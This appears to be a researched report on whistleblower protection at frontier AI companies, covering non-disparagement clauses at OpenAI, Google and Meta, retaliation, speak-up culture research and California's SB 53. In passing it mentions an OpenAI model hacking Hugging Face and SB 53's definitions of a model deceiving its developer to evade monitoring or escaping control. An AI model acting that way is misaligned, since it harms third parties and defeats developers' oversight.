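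The firm alleges four violations. It says OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also says staff were barred from disclosing agreements that broke securities law and had to waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, require the company to tell past and current employees about their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement.

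These allegations come from lawyers acting for one side, but they have precedent. An SEC rule forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over terms it had imposed on clients. By the standard applied to KBR, OpenAI's promise to drop its clauses would not have ended the matter.

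The SEC told Law360 that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. In a letter to Altman dated 1 August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

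The SEC's rule protects a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous only if the danger also involves something like misleading investors.

OpenAI's current policy reverses the position that the whistleblowers complained of. Staff can always report concerns to an outside authority without notifying the company first. But the policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct, and only its EU appendix describes when going public may be protected.

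### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. The company said it had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but admitted it had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It also said it would not enforce the old clauses against anyone raising safety concerns.

In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic committed not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause would remain free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. This would have prevented the secrecy of OpenAI's arrangement, which was its worst feature. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so new recruits would do well to ask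 for the same wording in their contracts, which the company usually can't change without their agreement. The commitment also covers only safety concerns, so a former employee could not rely on it to criticise Anthropic's lobbying.

Google's use of such clauses became public only in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, had resigned over the company's military work and told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures and that he had formally raised this in September without result. Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording, according to International Business Times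 UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that Google had removed the post-employment part from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that current staff told the Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too. They have a point, because a later executive can withdraw an assurance given on an internal message board much more easily than a signed amendment.

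British law already voids a contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. One Google employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". The purpose is hard to know, because companies do copy old contract language without thinking about it. Either way, the effect on a worried employee is much the same, particularly because the employee would have to work out whether a given criticism counts as a protected disclosure. Evidence of a crime or a danger to health and safety may qualify, but general unease about where the technology is heading may not.

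American law has a similar gap. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. The decision doesn't apply to supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted. The people who lead safety teams, who know the most about safety problems, may well count as supervisors.

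Meta has gone further than the other companies by enforcing its clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Meta, then called Facebook, from 2011 to 2017. Her memoir *Careless People* (2025) accuses executives of sexual harassment and the company of giving the Chinese government access to users' data. Meta went to an arbitrator, a private judge who replaces a court under the parties' contract, and obtained an emergency order that barred her from promoting the book. Louise Haigh, a British MP, said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach of the order.

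Meta responds that Wynn-Williams signed voluntarily and must keep to the agreement. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers told a California court in August 2026 that she had accepted arbitration along with a $780,000 payout. Meta's argument is serious, since adults can agree to stay silent for money and $780,000 is a large sum. Wynn-Williams disputes how voluntary her signature was. In her complaint, summarised in Truthout's *A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation*, she alleges that Meta would repay hundreds of thousands of dollars in travel costs she had covered for executives only if she signed. She also says that her family's health cover depended on signing while she was ill.

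She lost in court on 4 September 2026 because the judge found she had waited too long to sue. The judge held that she had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year first (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The ruling did not depend on whether her book was true. Anyone who receives such an order should ask a lawyer at once about going to court, because they may lose that option if they cooperate in the meantime.

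Wynn-Williams was not warning about a dangerous AI model, so her case is indirect evidence of how Meta would treat a safety researcher. But it does show that the company will spend more than a year enforcing a clause of this kind, which may discourage its AI staff from speaking out.

### What counts as retaliation

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy, or intended to discourage them or others from raising concerns in good faith. This covers threats of dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and harassment, as well as subtler treatment such as a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The definition is broad enough to include what AIWI's respondent feared. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Every employer needs an exclusion like this, or a single report would protect an incompetent employee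 from criticism or dismissal. But a manager who wants to punish a reporter would most naturally do it through a poor performance review, and only the word "honest" distinguishes that review from a legitimate one.

The good-faith test is fairly generous. A reporter needs a reasonable belief, which may turn out to be wrong, that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. A report counts as bad faith only if the reporter knows it is false or misleading. This leaves a small gap, because a sincere but unreasonable belief meets neither standard, and the company decides what is reasonable.

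A case at Alibaba suggests why it matters who decides whether a dismissal is retaliation. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after her internal complaints had led to no action. Alibaba fired the manager. In November it also fired her, for "spreading false information" and damaging the company's reputation, and it dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the matter internally. Alibaba's code of ethics forbids retaliation, but an employer that has judged a report to be false does not see firing the person who made it as retaliation.

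OpenAI says it may contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's standard is 12 months of monitoring, which no company meets. If an investigation takes 30 days and the company checks 45 days later, there is only about a 21% chance that an annual pay review, where retaliation could show up, has happened by then, whereas 12 months of monitoring would always include one.

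OpenAI's check also applies to certain kinds of misconduct report, such as harassment and discrimination, and starts when an investigation closes. AI Safety Concerns get only a review, so OpenAI promises no check for the people who raise them unless they later report retaliation separately.

Longer monitoring can't protect anonymous reporters, because nobody can track the career of someone they can't identify. The company could let reporters choose to give their name to one person outside their management chain. For the next year, the company would need that person's approval to dismiss or demote the reporter or cut their pay. Some employees would file a report just before a bad review to get this protection, but they would gain little more than a second opinion, since the approver could still allow the penalty.

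### Why retaliation is hard to prove

American employment is mostly at will, so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that a forbidden reason was the real one. Managers rarely write that reason down, and they often have several reasons at once. For example, a researcher who argued against a release for months may have been right about the model but also unpleasant to work with, which makes it harder to prove that the objections led to the dismissal.

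A pattern of retaliation does little to prove any single case. Suppose, hypothetically, that one employee in ten gets a poor review in a normal year and that reporting a concern doubles the risk. Half of the poor reviews that reporters receive would then have happened anyway, so each reporter could show only an even chance of retaliation, while civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. The company would also struggle to detect the pattern. Among 20 reporters it should expect four poor reviews instead of two, but even without retaliation there would be four or more about 13% of the time.

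Better evidence of retaliation is usually in the company's files, such as earlier reviews, messages between managers and records of how it treated others. A dismissed employee loses access to these on the last day. Copying them beforehand is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, treats taking its documents outside its systems as theft unless the law protects it. Keeping a private record of dates and conversations, without technical detail, is safer. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, once a person shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment.

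The two sides sometimes disagree about whether a dismissal took place. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind in London gave out flyers and sent colleagues emails opposing the company's work for the Israeli government, and he argues that this made him a whistleblower. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, he says that Google laid him off after meetings with a manager. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned. A tribunal would have to decide whether he resigned or was dismissed, whether the flyers were a protected disclosure or a political protest, and whether Google acted because of them.

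Companies also have legitimate reasons for saying little in public. Personnel files contain private information, other employees may have complained in confidence, and anything a spokesperson says can be used in a lawsuit. If a company fired someone for harassing a colleague, it may be unable to say so while that person tells journalists the firing was over safety concerns. A company that did retaliate will give the same "no comment", so outsiders should be slow to treat silence as evidence for either side. The former employee could consent to the release of the file, or both sides could accept an independent investigator and agree beforehand to publish the finding.

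### Where a reporter can get help

The best time to see a lawyer is before signing an exit agreement or sending a report. Law firms such as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto specialise in representing whistleblowers and can file a complaint without naming the client publicly, as that firm did over OpenAI's contracts. The SEC pays successful informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, so a lawyer can work for a share of the award. A warning that a model is dangerous may not lead to a penalty or an award, in which case the reporter has to pay the lawyer by the hour.

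Defence funds use donations to pay whistleblowers' legal costs. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in several industries, also helps with psychological care and personal safety. Even a generous fund cannot replace millions of dollars in lost equity, so these funds are more useful to people whose main fear is a lawsuit.

AIWI helps at an earlier stage, when an insider may not know whether a worry is justified and can't ask colleagues without revealing it. Its Third Opinion service lets people inside AI companies put questions to independent experts without sharing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether testing a weakened version of a model is normal practice without naming the model or the company. Psst, another non-profit, offers an encrypted digital safe where people can leave an account of what they have seen. Its staff can then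 look for others with the same concern so that they can come forward together.

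## Getting staff to speak and managers to listen

Lawyers, defence funds and hotlines help people who have already decided to report something, but many people never make that decision. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a study in which 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety because they feared for their reputation. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier AI companies, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still speak to a manager afterwards. But a ban on retaliation does little about this fear, because no policy can stop colleagues from finding someone annoying.

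People also stay quiet because they expect nothing to happen. AIWI writes in *Call on AI Companies* that AI employees fear trouble at work and also suspect that a report would be ineffective. Protecting them from punishment doesn't address the second concern.

### Why better teams can look worse

Much of the research on speaking up at work grew out of an unexpected result. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team that was counting medication errors in hospitals, expecting well-led units to make fewer. Her paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compares eight units. Those whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit had higher rates of detected errors, even after Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were.

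Edmondson came to suspect that the good units were admitting more mistakes, not making more. A second researcher, who did not know her results, interviewed and observed the nurses, and his findings supported her suspicion. CIO Insight's retelling of the study, *Organizational Behavior*, puts the gap between the best and worst units at more than tenfold. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) quotes two nurses from the same hospital. One said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while the other said of her own team, "You get put on trial!"

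A count of error reports can be misleading. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors a month and reports eight, while another makes 20 and reports two. Judged by reports alone, the first unit looks four times as dangerous, although it makes half as many errors.

Eight units is a small sample, and larger studies don't all show the same pattern. Among 279 nursing units in 146 American hospitals, those with a better learning climate had fewer medication errors. The two results may be compatible, because openness should lead people to admit more errors and, once they start learning from them, to make fewer. A count taken at one moment mixes the two effects.

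This means a frontier AI company can learn little from a team's silence. A head of research who hears six worries about testing from the biology team and none from the cybersecurity team will naturally look harder at biology, even though cybersecurity may have the worse problems.

### Psychological safety

Edmondson calls what the open units had "psychological safety", a belief shared by a team's members that they can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing, without embarrassment or punishment. It differs from friendliness, since a close-knit team may avoid disagreement to stay close-knit.

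For her 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed teams at one manufacturing company, and 427 people in 51 teams answered. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". She also asked managers who received each team's work, but were not on the team, to rate how well it learned and performed, and 135 replied.

Teams with more psychological safety also showed more learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation between the two, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move in perfect step, was 0.80 when team members rated both and 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning. The correlation between psychological safety and outsiders' ratings of performance was 0.47. The lower figures are more trustworthy because people who like their team tend to rate everything about it well. Once Edmondson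 allowed for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own ability had no separate link to learning, which matters for companies that hire very confident people.

A survey taken at a single time can't show whether psychological safety helps a team succeed or success makes the team feel safe. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, and confirmed that psychological safety is linked to outcomes at work. Pooling similar surveys doesn't remove their weaknesses, though. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covers 217 studies, all of which relied on self-reports and none of which observed behaviour. Researchers therefore know far more about whether people feel able to speak up than about whether they do, for example a week before a launch.

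How much a manager can change is also uncertain. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (2026) found that leaders' behaviour explained only about 4% of the variation in how safe neonatal intensive care staff felt, and about the same share of the variation in how much they said they spoke up. In Edmondson's 1999 survey, coaching by the team leader had a correlation of 0.63 with psychological safety, or about 40% of the variation, but team members rated both, which may have inflated the correlation. A listening course for managers would probably help a little. According to *Breaking the silence* (2026), psychological safety also depends on an organisation's history of rewarding or penalising people who speak up, which a course cannot change.

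### When managers hear and nothing changes

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organisational silence" for workplaces where most people withhold what they know about problems. Their paper proposes a theory and does not test it with data. They argue that the cause is usually senior managers who dislike bad news and believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. In their account, such managers centralise decisions and give staff few ways to raise criticism, so staff conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous.

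The theory doesn't fit frontier AI companies well, because their executives often share the worry. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could do grievous harm to the world, so he is unlikely to refuse to believe an employee who warns him of a danger. Staff at such a company may stay silent for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

Hospitals again provide the best evidence for this. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Edmondson and Tucker, 2003), Tucker watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals with a reputation for good nursing. Each nurse met a small failure, such as missing supplies or information, almost once an hour. In 93% of cases the nurse found a quick fix and carried on without telling anyone who might deal with the cause. The main reasons were that nurses took pride in coping alone and had no spare time, while fear played a small part.

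The same thing could easily happen in an AI company. In the earlier example of a biology test that ran on a weakened model, a conscientious engineer might stay late and rerun it on the right version. That makes the release safer, but no manager learns of the mistake, and whatever caused it is still there for the next team.

Some managers hear a warning and still don't act on it. AIWI reviewed the cases of six publicly named technology whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI identified some change at the company in each case. Shane Jones, for example, warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft never withdrew the product but has since updated some of its safety features. Six well-known cases can't show how often managers ignore a warning.

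### Answering a concern

In the example, the colleague brushed the engineer off by calling the difference small. A team lead who heard of this could ask how large the difference is and request an hour's comparison on a sample of the questions. Asking for this evidence turns the matter into a question about the model instead of an accusation against the colleague. The lead should also say who will decide and on what day.

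*Weaponizing the Appraisal* (2026), a paper on a Saudi multinational, summarises the research on leaders in similar terms. Leaders hear more dissent when they are accessible, invite disagreement, admit their own mistakes and respond without getting defensive. Shaming staff publicly and using performance appraisals as a threat destroy psychological safety. So a manager who has just received a complaint should not write the complainant's next review alone.

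Listening to staff takes time. If one concern in 25 turns out to be right and checking each takes a day, finding each real problem takes 25 days of work on average. That is little compared with the harm a dangerous release could do, but the checking can only happen if somebody has time for it in their schedule, which the nurses Tucker studied did not.

Disagreement also has to reach the people who approve a release. A simple way to do this is to list open objections in the release document. Each entry would give the objection in the objector's own words, the response, the name of the person who accepted the risk and the result that would change the decision. Objectors should see their entries before anyone signs. At OpenAI, Compliance reviews whether the approvers had enough information, and it could use such a list to check this quickly.

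Parts of this already exist. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company was to send its deployment decision and the internal feedback on it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors, before the release. Stelling and colleagues still gave Anthropic only 25% on challenging management, because the company sought feedback at its own discretion. OpenAI scored 50%, the joint highest, for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the leadership. But the leadership can decide without the group's participation, and then a list of objections might never be written. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or below.

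Lawyers may dislike written objections because a court could read them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists legal exposure among the reasons employees censor themselves, along with worries about confidentiality agreements and shared financial rewards. Shared rewards may discourage objections more than an employee's own loss would suggest. If a month's delay costs each of 2,000 employees $5,000 in equity value, the person who caused it loses $5,000, but their colleagues together lose almost $10 million.

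The paper's remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear statement of what staff may tell outside reviewers, all of which look sensible. It also suggests bonuses for compliance, but those could backfire. If a team earns a bonus when nobody finds a breach, anyone who reports one costs their teammates the bonus. Rewarding people for finding breaches, including their own, would encourage reporting instead.

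Anyone who raises a concern needs an answer, even if the company looked into the matter and disagrees, in which case it should explain why. A short monthly note to all staff on the concerns raised and their outcomes would reach anonymous reporters too. If the details could identify someone, the company can agree the wording with that person first.

### What companies commit to

SaferAI scores companies separately on speak-up culture and on risk culture, which is how far a company builds attention to risk into daily work. Like its other scores, these measure only what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

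| Company | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 75% | 10% or lower |
| xAI | 50% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% or lower | 75% |
| OpenAI | 10% or lower | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and four others | 10% or lower | 10% or lower |

NVIDIA got the highest score for risk culture because it interviews engineering teams about early signs of risk and holds regular safety drills. Interviews are a good answer to the nurses' problem, since an engineer who would never report a workaround may well mention it when asked. But NVIDIA's framework gives that engineer almost no protection. Microsoft's framework includes anonymous channels and a ban on retaliation, but there is little sign that anyone there asks staff about their concerns. A company could combine NVIDIA's interviews with Microsoft's protections.

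The other good scores for risk culture are based on weaker evidence. xAI earned its 50% partly for saying that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, and Anthropic earned the same score for compulsory security training.

Stelling and colleagues also scored "tone from the top", meaning whether leadership commits to managing risk. Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 got 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind got 10%. This is the weakest of the three measures, because a company can score on it by writing one sentence. xAI got credit for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

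The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, describes a good culture in more detail. Measure 8.3 of the Code, whose text is in *AI Act Documents*, asks signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what one looks like. In such a company, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and pay doesn't encourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on what they report. It tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities.

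The Code treats frequent use of a reporting channel as a good sign, which is consistent with the hospital research. Its weakness is that the seven items are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory can probably meet the measure without running a survey.

### What is known about the climate inside

The Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator for reporting culture, which looks at a company's behaviour instead of its policies. It covers how the company treated past whistleblowers, how it uses gag clauses, what its leaders say about critics, and who left over safety. Best practice under this indicator includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months.

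No frontier AI company appears to have published such a survey, and the institute's record for the nine companies it grades contains none. Some companies may run one privately, though publishing good results would do them little harm.

A company could also meet the 70% threshold while the people who matter most are afraid to speak. In a company with 1,000 employees, 100 might test models for dangerous capabilities. If all 100 are afraid to speak and 80% of the other 900 are not, the company scores 72% and passes. Edmondson found large differences between units in one hospital, so companies should publish results by department, leaving out groups so small that the figures would identify people.

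AIWI is trying to fill the gap from outside with its anonymous survey, which asks insiders what stops people speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. To check that respondents work at these companies, AIWI recruits through trusted routes, asks questions that only an insider could answer and monitors how people move through the form. The monitoring may put off the people who are most afraid. And because people choose whether to take part, even a large response won't produce a percentage comparable with the 70%.

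Without better data, much of the evidence comes from former employees. In May 2024 Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had recently left OpenAI, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Jan Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it builds artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work.

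*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety at the company remained in August 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" and said there was a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial. The estimate comes from one critic, and it is hard to say how unusual a loss of nearly half was without knowing OpenAI's normal turnover.

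Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in October 2026. Robinson thinks the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and cites an OpenAI model's hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said that he should have stayed to fight for a change of thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

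Leike and Robinson both had jobs that let them speak to senior people. Their accounts describe managers who didn't change course, and a better hotline would not have helped either of them. However, people who resign publicly have reasons to present the company as beyond repair, and satisfied colleagues rarely publish their views.

### Reading public dissent

Public criticism by staff may be a sign of a good AI company, just as more error reports can be a sign of a good hospital unit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose staff have criticised them repeatedly, received the three highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. The institute found no record of whistleblowing or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and graded all three D- or F. The lack of a record doesn't show that staff at those three companies have nothing to worry about. But journalists also watch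 the leading American companies much more closely, which would produce the same pattern even if their staff were no freer to speak.

The institute's own measure does not fit easily with the favourable view, because the institute treats few leaks as a sign that companies deal with problems internally. Few leaks could just as well mean that people are frightened.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 offers evidence for both sides. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Another was glad he had taken the conversation public. Some staff at the leading companies urged top executives to pause development. Within days, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside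 its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. These responses suggest that staff were not afraid to speak and that managers were listening.

On the other hand, Coxon left the company to say it. His colleagues had apparently been saying the same thing for a while, and the executives responded publicly only after his posts became a worldwide story. The Irish Times also reports that employees discussed the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners as well as in office messaging channels, which suggests that some of them did not want the company to listen in.

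A better test of openness is whether employees who publicly disagree with a release, without revealing secrets, still have the same job and the same access to computing power a year later. Their colleagues will notice, just as they notice dismissals. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the two events were unrelated, but the remaining staff have no way to check.

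## Taking a concern to the authorities or the public

Some employees raise a concern, get a proper hearing and still believe their company is about to do something dangerous. They can then go to a public authority or to the public. How well the law protects them depends on where they work, what kind of contract they hold and whether the company's action would break a rule.

### The Right to Warn letter

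In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six of the eight former employees signed by name, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

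The signatories wrote that companies know a great deal about the abilities and weaknesses of their models but have only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks "are not yet regulated".

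The letter asked companies to accept four principles. They have fared unevenly.

1. No contract should forbid criticism about risks, and no company should punish such criticism by blocking vested pay. OpenAI had promised to drop its clauses twelve days earlier, and Anthropic renounced its own in July 2024. Google changed its terms only in 2026 and only for new hires, and Meta has enforced its clause.
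2. Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer anonymous reporting, but staff have to trust the company's word that it can't identify them, and neither company's line leads to an independent organisation.
3. Staff should be free to raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets. Anthropic came close with the promise in version 2.2 of its safety framework that its contracts would not stop people from doing so. OpenAI lets staff go to any authority without telling the company first, which is useful but is not the same as going public.
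4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. No frontier AI company appears to have accepted this. OpenAI treats a media leak of confidential information as misconduct.

On the last point, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They wanted staff to be free to go public for as long as no such process existed.

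### California

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but LawAI notes that it does not protect those who report dangers that involve no breach. SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends protection to some reports of danger.

The extension benefits only a "covered employee", which the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows an increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security,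 since they guard the weights, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, an engineer who trains models can't be sure of being covered.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to think that the company is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger", and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

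- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A researcher who expects a model to help ten unconnected criminals poison 20 people each probably has no protection for reporting the danger. The 200 victims are four times the threshold, but no single incident reaches it. LawAI also reads the definition as excluding a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. Harm from AI persuasion, which Haykel feared existing rules might miss, isn't on the list either.

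LawAI worries that this test will deter people from reporting, because nobody can reliably estimate how many victims a new kind of accident would have. The "reasonable cause" standard helps a little, since employees who turn out to be wrong can keep their protection. Leaving the number of victims out of the test, as some other states do, would help more.

An employee who can't meet the test may still be able to report a breach of SB 53 itself, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who do so. SB 53 requires large companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so many things can count as a breach.

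In the earlier example, an engineer found that a biological weapons test had run on a weakened version of a model. That broke no law, but a large company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and a summary that relies on this test without mentioning the weakened version could well be misleading. A practice that was only worrying on day 1 may therefore become a reportable breach on day 22, when the model is already out.

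Covered employees can report a danger to California's Attorney General, who runs a hotline, or to a federal authority. They can also tell a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list of recipients leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because the companies send their own incident reports there. It also leaves out journalists and the public, even when the danger is imminent.

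SB 53 requires companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Directors would then see a report even if the executive who received it had dismissed it. Anthropic's default route lacks this quarterly sharing. Employees can use the SB 53 channel if they report in good faith, but they have a claim for retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could file an honest but thinly supported report, lose their anonymity and have no remedy under the new section. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

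### Winning a case under SB 53

SB 53 helps whistleblowers most once a dispute reaches court. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a judge finds that an employee's report contributed to their dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee had to prove that the report made the difference, they would lose. Under SB 53 the company loses, because it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, and 60% falls well short of that standard. This would help a researcher who was right about a model but was also difficult to work with.

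A judge can also order temporary relief while the case runs, for example by stopping a dismissal. When deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This is a sensible response to shared fear, because colleagues would see the reporter still at work instead of only reading about a settlement two years later.

LawAI puts the fine for breaking SB 53's whistleblower rules at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee, who can recover damages and legal fees, is a stronger deterrent.

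It is also unclear what a report would achieve. According to LawAI, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Even if an employee reports a concern properly and keeps their job, the company could still release the model on schedule.

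It is also unclear which companies SB 53 covers. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, and only OpenAI as above the revenue threshold. The list may have grown since, but companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may have to check whether the law applies before relying on it.

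The San Francisco Public Press reports that the governor's expert panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, and that legislators bargained with the industry in the last weeks before the bill passed. The final text does not protect contractors, who often do the red teaming, or the outside organisations that evaluate models.

### Illinois, New York and Congress

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's wording. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

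Section 20 covers the same employees as California's law and has the same danger test and anonymous channel with monthly updates. It improves on California's law by letting staff report to the state agency that receives the companies' incident reports. But it has no equivalent of California's rules on proof, temporary orders and legal fees. The Act lists no fine for retaliation and creates no right for individuals to sue over violations.

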